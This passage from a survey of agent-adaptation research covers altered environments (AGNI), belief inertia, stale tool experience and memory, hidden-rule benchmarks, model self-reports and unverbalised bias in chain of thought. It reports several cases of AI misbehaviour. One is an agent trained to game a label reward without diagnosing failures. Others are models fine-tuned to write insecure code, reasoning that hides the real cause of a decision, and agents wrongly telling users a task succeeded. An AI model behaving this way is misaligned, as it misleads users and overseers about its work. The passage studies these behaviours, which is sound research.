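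In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) that deliberately changes an agent's working environment. It takes a task the agent can solve, finds an assumption that the successful attempt relied on, and makes that assumption false. The instructions and the grading program stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

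### Breaking one assumption

One task asks the agent to start a server for MLflow, a program that keeps track of machine-learning models, then train a small model and register it there. AGNI, which uses GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model, works as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. Here they relied on `nohup`, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes.
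3. It designs and builds a change that breaks one assumption. In this case it adds a fake `nohup`, which the computer finds before the real one and which refuses to launch the server. The server still starts without `nohup`.
4. AGNI checks that the original model solution now fails and that an adapted solution succeeds.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve adapting to the change, and no attempt may cheat the marking program.

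A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, got the same error, "Operation not permitted", in two attempts. In one, it read the log, identified `nohup` as the problem, started the server without it, confirmed the server responded, and passed all three tests. In the other, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got a server running.

Some changes produce no error. In another task, the agent must count log lines containing words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the logs in a different text encoding, which puts extra zero bytes between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the bytes and decoded the files correctly. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated them as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported that the words did not occur.

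GPT-5.5 also rated the 345 changes in the test sets for plausibility, and 72% scored 4 or 5 out of 5. This is weak evidence that the changes resemble what happens on real computers, because the same model designed them.

### How far success falls

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of paired tasks, with five attempts at each task. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded:

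| Test set | Seven-model average, original | Average, altered | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, altered | Grok-4.20, original | Grok-4.20, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1 | 53.4 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| TB-Lite | 63.6 | 37.6 | 93.2 | 71.7 | 48.3 | 16.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 88.8 | 79.7 | 40.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between the two scores is the adaptation gap. It doesn't estimate how often software updates make agents fail, because AGNI kept only changes that broke a known solution. This selection also pushes GPT-5.5's results in opposite directions, since the changes target its habits but it had to solve every altered task at least once. The other models did encounter the same obstacles, as agents used the altered part of the system in 91–99% of attempts across all models and test sets.

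Success on the original tasks is a poor predictor of success on the altered ones. On the original Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 94.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.4%, but on the altered versions GPT-5.4-mini scored 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.2%. More reasoning before each step helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's score on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, whereas Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adapted well with its reasoning switched off.

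Part of the gap could arise because the altered tasks need more work, even for an agent with no wrong expectations. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a disclosure test, in which the instructions stated the change but not how to deal with it. The share of the lost success that disclosure recovers is

(P_disclosed − P_altered) / (P_original − P_altered)

where each P is a success rate. On Endless Terminals this averaged 71.7%, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to discover the change, and the rest from the difficulty of working around it. But disclosure names the cause as well as the existence of the change, so it can't show whether agents fail to notice the problem or fail to explain it.

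### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To separate these failures, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the attempts on altered tasks. An agent recognised the change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, diagnosed it if it identified the cause well enough to act, and revised its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle. (The next section covers tests that ask agents directly what has changed.) On Endless Terminals, these are the percentages of attempts that reached each stage:

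| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised | 77.5 | 47.1 |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.5 noticed the change equally often but differed in what they did next. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. After one repetition, Grok-4.20's next step was another repetition 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 nearly always dealt with the changes it noticed, so most of its remaining failures began with a change it never recognised.

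Revisions succeeded more often when they followed a diagnosis (96% against 68% for GPT-5.5, and 64% against 20% for Grok-4.20). This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the success, because changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix.

### Training on altered environments

In CoinRun, someone had to think of varying the coin's position. AGNI automates part of that decision by reading the assumptions off successful attempts. Singh and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO, the algorithm described in the previous section. One training set contained 8,000 original tasks, and another contained 4,000 originals and an altered version of each. The results on held-out Endless Terminals tasks were:

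| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Altered score as a share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Original and altered pairs | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| Pairs, with a label for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

The model kept a fifth of its success rate when the environment changed, both before and after training on the original tasks. That training widened the gap between its scores on original and altered tasks from 29 to 46 points because its score on the original tasks rose, not because it became less adaptable. Adding altered tasks to the training raised the share it kept to about half without lowering its score on the original tasks.

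Adaptation can also improve without training in altered environments. ECHO, a method that adds training to predict the terminal's output, reached 26.3% on altered tasks and 68.7% on the originals after training only on the originals. Perhaps learning what output to expect helps a model detect when the output is wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

Singh and colleagues call the labels in the last row meta-actions. The agent outputs one with each command to indicate whether it is executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Asking an already trained model to output these labels raised its score on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9%.

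Rewarding particular labels was much less useful. One scheme gave the agent a small bonus if, after a failure, it used a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried a new fix. The scheme also penalized failed and repeated commands. After training, the agent used one of those labels within two commands of failing 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and its success rate on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The model had learned to supply the labels without getting better at finding the cause of a failure. Two other schemes improved success by less than one percentage point.

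AGNI generated the changes to both the training and the test tasks, so some of the improvement may come from learning the kinds of change that GPT-5.5 tends to produce. On TB-Lite, whose original tasks come from a different source, training on pairs raised success on altered tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. AGNI can also break only those assumptions that at least one of its sampled solutions relied on.

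### Observations that leave a belief unchanged

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens inside a model when it overlooks evidence. The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. An agent might read that there is a knife on the countertop and then plan to keep looking for one. Such an expectation is biased rather than stale, because it was never correct.

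Their probe pauses the agent and adds a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether a key is in a box. It then compares the scores, called logits, that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. With ℓ for the score, h for the history, q for the question and h₀ for an empty history, the probe calculates

β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(h₀, q) − ℓ_no(h₀, q)]

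The second bracket removes any general tendency to favor one answer to that question. Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of β when the true answer is "no", so a positive β always means a correct belief.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent had neglected an observation, and probed the relevant belief at three moments. Before the agent acted, the probe's value was close to zero. After the action but before its result, the value was strongly negative, so the model had already formed a wrong expectation of the outcome. When the result arrived, the value rose slightly but stayed negative. They call this belief inertia.

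The researchers chose these cases because they showed the neglect, so they cannot show how common belief inertia is. The negative value at the end is also unsurprising. In a separate check, the probe matched the agent's next written thought in 96% of cases where that thought implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes", so it should usually be wrong when the next thought is wrong. The timing of the error is more informative, because the error appeared when the agent acted, before it saw the result. A long history does not explain most cases, since 95% still showed the problem when Wang and colleagues cut the history to its last two turns.

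Adding a correct description of the situation to the history made the probed belief positive and raised the success rate. As in the disclosure test, the agents could use the fact once someone told them.

Wang and colleagues propose a method called Estimate-Verify-Update. At each step, the agent writes what it expected, compares this with what it observed, and writes a new summary of the situation before choosing an action. The paper presents the expectation as a prediction made before the agent considers the observation. However, the prompt already includes the observation when the agent writes its expectation, so the agent may adjust the expectation to fit.

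The method helped more when used in training than in prompting. Adding it to a standard prompt that asks for reasoning before each action raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 47.6% to 49.8%, about three more tasks out of 134. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO improved from 70.8% to 79.1%. Across three simulated environments, the average gain was 3.3 percentage points from prompting and 10.4 from training.

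The summary also replaces most of the history the agent would otherwise have to read. In a test with the Qwen model, this cut the average number of tokens per task from 1,213 to 893, even though the agent wrote more at each step. Estimate-Verify-Update scored 70.8% on unfamiliar science tasks, compared with 64.9% for a rival method that only summarises, so shortening the history doesn't explain the whole gain.

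### When the agent's own experience is out of date

Many agents keep records of earlier work so that they don't have to learn a tool again. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when a tool changes but its replies don't show the change. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. A service that received the wrong field ignored it and sent its usual confirmation, so the agent would create an event with no participants and tell the user that it had been set up correctly.

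Six models first completed a task themselves, then did a similar one. The second task ran either on the same version, which made the experience valid, or on the other version, which made it out of date. A third group had no earlier task. A program checked what the service had actually stored. The success rates were:

| What the agent could find out before acting | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
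|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition lists the current fields or values | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Only the documentation explains what a number means | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Nothing explains what a number means | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The first row is the clearest case of an agent ignoring evidence, because the agent wrote `attendees` even though the definition it was given used `guests`. In the last row, the agent had no evidence of the change before it acted. The meaning of a number might have changed from "highest priority" to "lowest", and the documentation gave only the permitted range. Relying on the last known meaning was a reasonable guess, but the agent's mistake was not checking the result.

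Whether experience is worth keeping therefore depends on how often tools change. If a share d of tools has changed since the agent last used them, experience raises average success in the last row when

100(1 − d) + 23d > 63

which means that d must be below about 48%. In the second row the limit is about 21%. In the first row, agents without experience already succeeded every time, so experience could save them work but could not improve the result.

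Experience also made agents less likely to look things up. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it every time, while agents with experience searched it before acting in at most 6% of attempts, whether or not their experience was still valid. Success after a change fell as experience increased, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. The averaging agent in the first section showed the same pattern.

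After a change in the environment, success fell less for agents with written notes than for agents with a full record of the conversation. In tasks that required information from the earlier session, it fell from 99% to 72% for agents with a file of their own notes, and from 100% to 47% for agents with the whole conversation. Agents with notes looked things up more often, though Xu and colleagues did not test whether that explains the difference.

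They then tried several remedies for agents with out-of-date experience:

| Addition | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service has been updated | 50% | Not tested |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | Not tested |
| The same instruction beside the user's request | 99% | 25% |
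| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

The standing instruction probably failed because agents regarded it as already done. They followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the later ones. Checking the result was the only remedy that helped much with both kinds of documentation, but it took 6.5 calls to the model per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 for an agent whose experience was still valid.

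One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its results without being told to. Even with complete documentation and an up-to-date tool definition, it began with the outdated usage in 88% of attempts, but it corrected every error. Its prior was as outdated as the other models', and it did better because it checked its results.

Tests of agent memory can miss this problem if researchers write the agent's history themselves. When Xu and colleagues supplied a history in which the agent checked its result, the models copied the check and succeeded in 88% of attempts after a change, compared with 46% when they had the agents' own histories. The services were simple, the tasks were short, and each service changed in only one detail. An agent system with built-in checks might do better.

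### Memories that a new fact makes obsolete

A personal assistant has a similar problem with what it remembers about people and events. Many memory systems retrieve the stored entries most similar to the question, but old and new versions of a fact are about equally similar to the question. In the main test of *StaleBench* (2026), with questions such as which team a cyclist rides for now, retrieval returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

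If an old and a new memory entry describe the same thing, the system can replace the old one. In one such test in *TEPA* (2026), a memory that replaced outdated entries scored 89%, compared with 63% for a version that did not. A simple rule of always using the latest entry also scored 89%.

Replacing an old record with a new one on the same subject fails when a fact about a different subject makes the old record outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg without referring to cycling. The assistant should then stop planning bicycle commutes. Local forgetting, which deletes only old records close to a new one, would have the same weakness.

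Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios and hid each pair of messages in a long conversation history. In some, both messages concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives. In others, as with the broken leg, the new message stated a different fact that affected the old one. They used three prompts for each scenario. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, another was worded as if it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day…"), and the third was an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week.

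The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o-mini, an older and much weaker model, scored 8.7% alone but 68.0% with CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues designed. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem, same fact | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem, related fact |
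|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | 92 | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Assumes the old fact | 30 | 14 | 78 | 75 |
| Ordinary request | 71 | 55 | 32 | 43 |

Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but it seldom flagged the problem when the user took the old fact for granted. LightMem, another memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, yet the answers were wrong in 99% of those cases. Failure to find the new information is therefore not the main cause of such errors.

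CUPMem deals with the conflict when new information arrives, before anyone asks about it. A language model looks for older memories that the news might affect, including those on related subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it as out of date, replace it or treat the matter as unknown. *TRACE* (2026) reports a later test with a Qwen model in which CUPMem scored about 82% on one group of 20 scenarios with related facts, so its success does not depend on GPT-4o-mini. But it did worst on ordinary requests, which are probably what an assistant receives most often, and Gemini was well ahead on these.

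Some of the benchmark's correct answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who lives in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion into a boot, and the answer marked correct is that the user has moved. But the user might only be travelling, so a system that discarded the old address at once could be wrong. A careful assistant would become less sure of the address and perhaps ask.

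Marking a memory as out of date is safer than deleting it because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, the memory may still be a correct record of the past. The user with the broken leg did cycle to work before the injury, and may do so again once the leg has healed.

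## Whether a model can state the expectation it acts on

An assistant can mark a memory as out of date because the memory is a piece of text. An expectation in a model's weights isn't written down, so researchers have mostly inferred such expectations from behaviour, by moving a coin or breaking a command and watching what the model does. Asking the model would take less work, but its answer is useful only if it matches its behaviour. A model might state the right rule but follow a different one, or perform well without being able to state the rule it follows.

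### Asking for a hidden rule before and after it changes

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 256 decision tasks with hidden rules. Eight measurements describe each case, but only three, called factors, affect which action is best. The agent chooses among four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest, for twelve batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it may invent up to 16 test cases, called probes, and see what every action would earn on them.

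After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the environment replaces one factor in the rule and reverses the effect of another. The researchers tell the agent in its instructions that the rule might change, but not whether or when it will. Just before the change and again at the end, they ask the agent which factors matter and whether a higher value of each calls for stronger or milder action. They infer the agent's view of the change by comparing the two reports, and never ask it directly what changed. They also keep these reports out of the agent's later context, so that writing the rule down cannot affect its decisions.

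In one episode, the agent schedules factory work and can leave an order where it is, move it within its production line, authorise overtime or send it to another line. At first, stronger action is better when more labour remains, a machine will take longer to recover, or the line's throughput is falling. After the seventh batch, forecast machine downtime replaces recovery time as a factor, and stronger action is better when throughput is rising rather than falling.

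GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, described the original factors and their directions correctly. After the change, it ran two probes that differed only in the throughput trend, which was −1 in one and +1 in the other. The payoffs depend on a hidden score s between −1 and 1, where a higher score favours stronger action. The payoff of action k is

uₖ = (1/3)(4wₖ/Σwⱼ − 1), with wₖ = exp(−8(s − cₖ)²)

where the four values of c are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Working backwards from the payoffs, s rose from about −0.17 in the first probe to −0.08 in the second. The agent therefore had evidence that rising throughput now called for stronger action. But the second-mildest action was clearly the best in both probes, so an agent that looked only at the best action would have noticed nothing.

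The next batch included an order on a line whose throughput was falling steeply. GPT-6 Sol chose the strongest action and earned −0.33, the lowest possible payoff to two decimal places, when the best action would have earned 0.50. At the end it correctly named forecast downtime as a factor, but still said that falling throughput called for stronger action. That was wrong about the factory, but it explains the agent's choice.

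### Reversed effects are harder to report than new factors

The benchmark measures decisions by calibrated accuracy. If p is the average payoff on a scale from the worst action (0) to the best (1), and b is the average that random choices would earn, then

calibrated accuracy = (p − b)/(1 − b)

Random choices therefore score 0% and perfect ones 100%. Change recognition scores the agent's two reports. Every change has three parts: a factor that drops out, a factor that comes in, and a reversal. If the reports imply n parts, m of them correct, the agent scores 2m/(n + 3). In the factory episode, GPT-6 Sol's reports implied two parts, both correct, so it scored 4/5, or 80%, despite missing the reversal.

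These are the results for six of the eight models, in per cent. The last two columns give the share of replacement parts and reversals that the reports captured:

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Replacements | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 73.6 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 49.2 | 19.6 |
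| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 31.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Across all eight models, the reports captured 33.5% of replacement parts but only 10.8% of reversals. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if both of its reports name the factor and its correct direction. Gemini's reports named 66.9% of the relevant factors on average. If each report had independently named the reversed factor at that rate and always given the right direction, Gemini would have captured about 45% of reversals. It captured 27.7%, so the stricter scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

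Agents failed to revise their reports at all in 36.3% of episodes, and GPT-6 Luna failed to do so in 65.6% of its episodes. An agent can detect a reversal directly by repeating an old probe, because the same case gives a different result after the reversal. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old probe per episode on average, while Gemini repeated about ten. Within each model, episodes with more repeated probes tended to have better change recognition, though the correlation was modest (0.37).

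Some of the weaker models' reports may contain almost no information. The benchmark also scores how well agents identify the three factors, with a measure that penalizes both omissions and false inclusions. An agent that named all eight measurements would score 54.5%. Llama scored 52.5%, mostly by naming too many measurements, so its score is not evidence that it had learned which factors mattered.

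### Better decisions without better reports

By default, the benchmark removes completed cases from the agent's context and leaves only the payoffs. When Wang, Lai and colleagues left the cases in, DeepSeek's calibrated accuracy rose from 52.9% to 70.3%, but its change recognition stayed at about 44%. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 51.5%, while its change recognition stayed at about 10%. The agents may have compared each new case with similar old ones, which can work without a general rule.

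An agent can also get better at describing a change without making much better decisions. When the researchers made probing compulsory, Qwen3.8-27B's change recognition rose from 25.9% to 38.7%, but its calibrated accuracy rose by only one point.

The scores compare each report with the true rule, not with the agent's own decisions. Researchers could also test whether the agent's latest report predicts each decision. If it usually did, even when the decisions were wrong, the agent would be reporting the expectation it acts on.

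### Reporting what training examples have in common

In AdaExploreBench, the evidence for the rule is in the agent's context. It is less obvious that a model could report a rule it absorbed from thousands of separate training examples. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (training them further on a small, specialised dataset).

In one task, each training example gave the result of a single coin flip, written as a short piece of Python code. The four coins had meaningless names. Two were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the fine-tuned models and 80% of the time for the other half. No example stated a coin's bias. The researchers then asked the models questions such as whether a coin had landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100 flips.

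All the models preferred the answer 80, so their preferred answers alone did not show which coins they had trained on. But the models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly, and the strength of this preference was enough to identify the training coins for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Telling such coins apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined information from many examples.

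However, the models had learned an exaggerated bias. When they predicted flips, those trained on 70% coins gave the favoured side a probability of about 82%, and those trained on 80% coins gave it about 97%. The data were correct, so this biased prior came from the learning process. A model trained on a 70% coin that answers "80" is wrong about the coin but almost right about its own predictions. When the researchers rescored free-form answers against the learned probabilities, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell. The experiment shows that models can report something about their training data, but not whether they can report the bias they acquired.

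Other tasks gave similarly mixed results. After training only on distances between known cities and a place with a label such as "City 50337", GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time across five such places. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, it could correctly define many simple functions, but it showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. When it had up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them, it essentially failed the coin and city tasks, which suggests that the trained model did not work out its answers by recalling examples when asked.

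### Reporting a learned tendency

Betley, Bao and colleagues found in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour, although they had never been trained on descriptions of it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these tests on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to make its partner say a secret word.

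They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the training 100% of the time for risky choices, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words.

The training could change very little in each model. Bozoukov and colleagues added the product of a column of numbers B and a row of numbers A to one weight matrix W, and trained only A and B. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

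(W + αBA)x = Wx + α(Ax)B

where α is a fixed scale. Because Ax is a single number, the training can only shift the output along the direction of B, by an amount that depends on the input. Adding one constant vector to the original model's activations worked about as well, with shares of 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%.

A shift this simple could produce true answers without any knowledge of the behaviour. If a vector makes all risk-related outputs more likely, the model will both choose risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. Asking the altered model about another person's attitude to risk would help test this, because a model reporting its own tendency should not give the same answer about everyone.

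The vectors were at least specific to their subject. The vector from the insecure-code model led to matching answers about risk in only 10–11% of cases, and the vector from the risk model led to matching answers about code in 18–22%. A model that accurately reports one tendency therefore may not be able to report others.

*Looking Inward* (2024) offers a better way to rule out guessing. It trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour from the same data. The models predicted themselves better than the others could. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is good evidence that the models had some self-knowledge, but they had been trained specifically to make such predictions, unlike ordinary models asked about their biases.

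### What makes a stated rule accurate

A stated rule can accurately describe the world, the model, or neither. Researchers can check one such rule, "the key opens the chest unless it has failed twice", using the small models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained.

The sentence, read as a description of those models, predicts that they will use the key after one failure and the hammer after two. Where locks changed 5% of the time, reinforcement learning made both choices more likely, so the same sentence described the models better after training. But where locks changed 30% of the time, the trained models usually switched to the hammer after one failure, so the sentence is wrong about what they do with those chests. It is also only roughly right as a claim about the world, even where locks rarely change, because after two failures the key would still open the chest on about a third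 of further attempts.

Whether such a sentence is a true report, a plausible guess or only an approximation depends on how it holds up in further tests:

| Kind of statement | If training reverses the behaviour | In new situations |
|---|---|---|
| True report | The statement changes to match | It predicts the model's choices, including unusual ones |
| Plausible guess | The statement stays the same | It is right only where the model behaves as one would expect |
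| Approximate rule | The statement may or may not change | It predicts familiar cases but fails in some others |

New situations matter for testing a model's stated expectation because several rules can fit the same past choices, as they did in CoinRun. To be useful, the statement also has to be specific enough that some choice could contradict it, whereas "I consider all the relevant factors" is compatible with any choice.

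### Influences missing from the written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can omit the factor that decided the answer, even though it reads like an explanation of that answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) calls a factor an unverbalised bias if it systematically changes a model's decisions and the model never cites it as a reason.

Suppose a model assesses two job applications that are identical except for a hint about the applicant's background, and recommends only one. Its reasoning might mention experience and qualifications in both cases. All of its statements could be true without explaining why the decisions differ, and a reader who saw only one application couldn't tell that the explanation was missing.

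The paper's method automates this comparison. A language model suggests concepts that might affect the decisions and produces versions of the inputs that differ in one concept. The method then checks whether the decisions change and whether the reasoning cites the concept as a justification. It needs no access to the tested model's weights. Earlier work relied on people to think of possible biases. This method relies on the language model's suggestions, so it can miss a bias that isn't among them.

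A model's answer can also openly contradict its reasoning. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers labelled 257 chains of thought from a study of gender bias. The reasoning was about as likely to be logically coherent whatever type of answer followed, and some coherent chains ended in a biased answer. Some biased answers came with openly biased statements. In other cases, the model chose at random or against its own reasoning, exploited the grammar of the question, replaced the question with another, or appealed to an outside authority.

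A chain of thought can still be useful evidence if researchers treat it as behaviour, without assuming that it accurately explains the model's answer. *BiasTrace* (2026) labels kinds of reasoning and tests how well they predict biased answers. Overthinking was the most notable predictor, even though it can look neutral. This correlation does not show that overthinking causes the bias, since difficult or ambiguous questions might lead to both. The paper also leaves open whether the pattern holds for other models, other languages and free-form answers.

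These methods detect biases by comparing answers or labelling text, so they can work even if the model doesn't represent its own bias internally. This is an advantage because the probes described earlier were poor at detecting conflicts between old and new facts in a model's activations.

### Rules that a program can apply

Once a rule exists as text or code, a program can apply it even if the language model would not. *Code over Words* (2026) studies the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the current rules are visible on the board as sentences made of word blocks, such as WALL IS STOP. If the player pushes one of those blocks out of line, walls no longer stop anything. Forming ROCK IS YOU lets the player control the rock.

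A model's prior that walls are solid or skulls are dangerous is then unreliable, so the paper proposes basing the model's reasoning on code. For example, a program could keep a list of the objects that block movement and delete "wall" from it when the sentence breaks. A planner that uses the list would then treat walls as passable, despite the usual meaning of "wall". The approach is simplest in a game like this one, where the player can read the new rule off the board. In AdaExploreBench, the agent has to discover the rule first.

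Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built a system that discovers rules and withdraws them when they fail. It stores each belief in the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

meaning that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, the result will be Y. The system works as follows:

1. When a result contradicts a prediction, or the agent lacks information it needs for a decision, the system forms one or more hypotheses.
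2. It tests them against later events or runs an experiment, with the criteria for success fixed in advance.
3. It lets a hypothesis guide decisions only after support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects. The event that suggested the hypothesis does not count.
4. When a counterexample appears, it narrows the rule, suspends it or retires it, depending on how much support remains.

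This can correct a biased prior as well as a stale one. In ALFWorld, an agent without learned rules expected it could cool a mug from across the kitchen. Nothing happened, and the agent ran out of its 50 moves. EvoBelief had already learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that the agent must stand at the open fridge holding the object. It moved to the fridge first and finished the task in ten moves.

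To test stale rules, the researchers used MiniGrid, a game in which the agent needs a key to reach a box in the next room. The red key matches the door but never works. The blue key works for 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent gets no notice of the switch. Two versions of the game also add an unusual requirement. The percentages of episodes solved were:

| Version | No learned rules, before switch | No learned rules, after switch | EvoBelief, before switch | EvoBelief, after switch |
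|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the key matters | 48 | 50 | 83 | 78 |
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0 | 0 | 62 | 95 |
| The door needs a second push with empty hands | 2 | 0 | 78 | 82 |

Each rule has a record, so a reader can follow one through the switch. In the fifth episode of one run, EvoBelief adopted the rule that the door opens if the agent holds the blue key. It dropped this rule within three moves because it ignored whether the door was locked. In the sixth episode, EvoBelief adopted a version that required a locked door and also included the positions of the other keys. Those positions don't affect the lock, so the rule was only an approximation, but it worked until the switch. The rule then failed in episodes 21 and 22, and EvoBelief discarded the old evidence. By episode 26, EvoBelief had confirmed a new rule involving the green key.

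Much of the benefit came from experimenting. In one comparison, the full system solved 69.6% of episodes. A version that formed and tested rules but never acted on them solved 57.1%, because the experiments often opened the door. Removing the requirement for repeated confirmation made no clear difference, with 68.3% of episodes solved.

That requirement would probably matter more in a world with chance events, which MiniGrid lacks. Suppose a good key jams one time in five, as in the game with the chest, and the agent tries it once in each of 20 episodes. The key has a 93% chance of jamming at least twice. If any two failures were enough to discard the evidence, the system would usually abandon a correct rule. Wang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such settings need statistical tests instead of simple counts.

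EvoBelief also does not show that a language model can correct itself by stating its expectation. On MiniGrid, ordinary code forms the rules from logged events, checks them and plans with them. The language model that proposes actions does not receive the rules or any notice that the system has overridden its choice. Its prior does not change, and without the stored rules it would presumably try the red key again. The disclosure test, in which researchers told software agents what had changed, is better evidence that a model can use a correct statement when it has one.

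Tests in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated laboratory, also show that an agent can succeed at a task without correctly stating the rule behind it. In the harder version of a task about plant nutrients, an agent called Hypothesizer completed 9 of 12 instances but earned no credit for knowing the hidden rule. EvoBelief completed 10 and earned 33% of that credit. In another task, each reactor had to be tuned to a frequency that depended on a measurable property of its crystal. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 ordinary instances and 7 of 12 hard ones by fitting an equation to its own measurements. When the researchers supplied an equation from other instances and allowed no experiments, EvoBelief identified the right property but not the right coefficients, and completed none of the ten instances tested.
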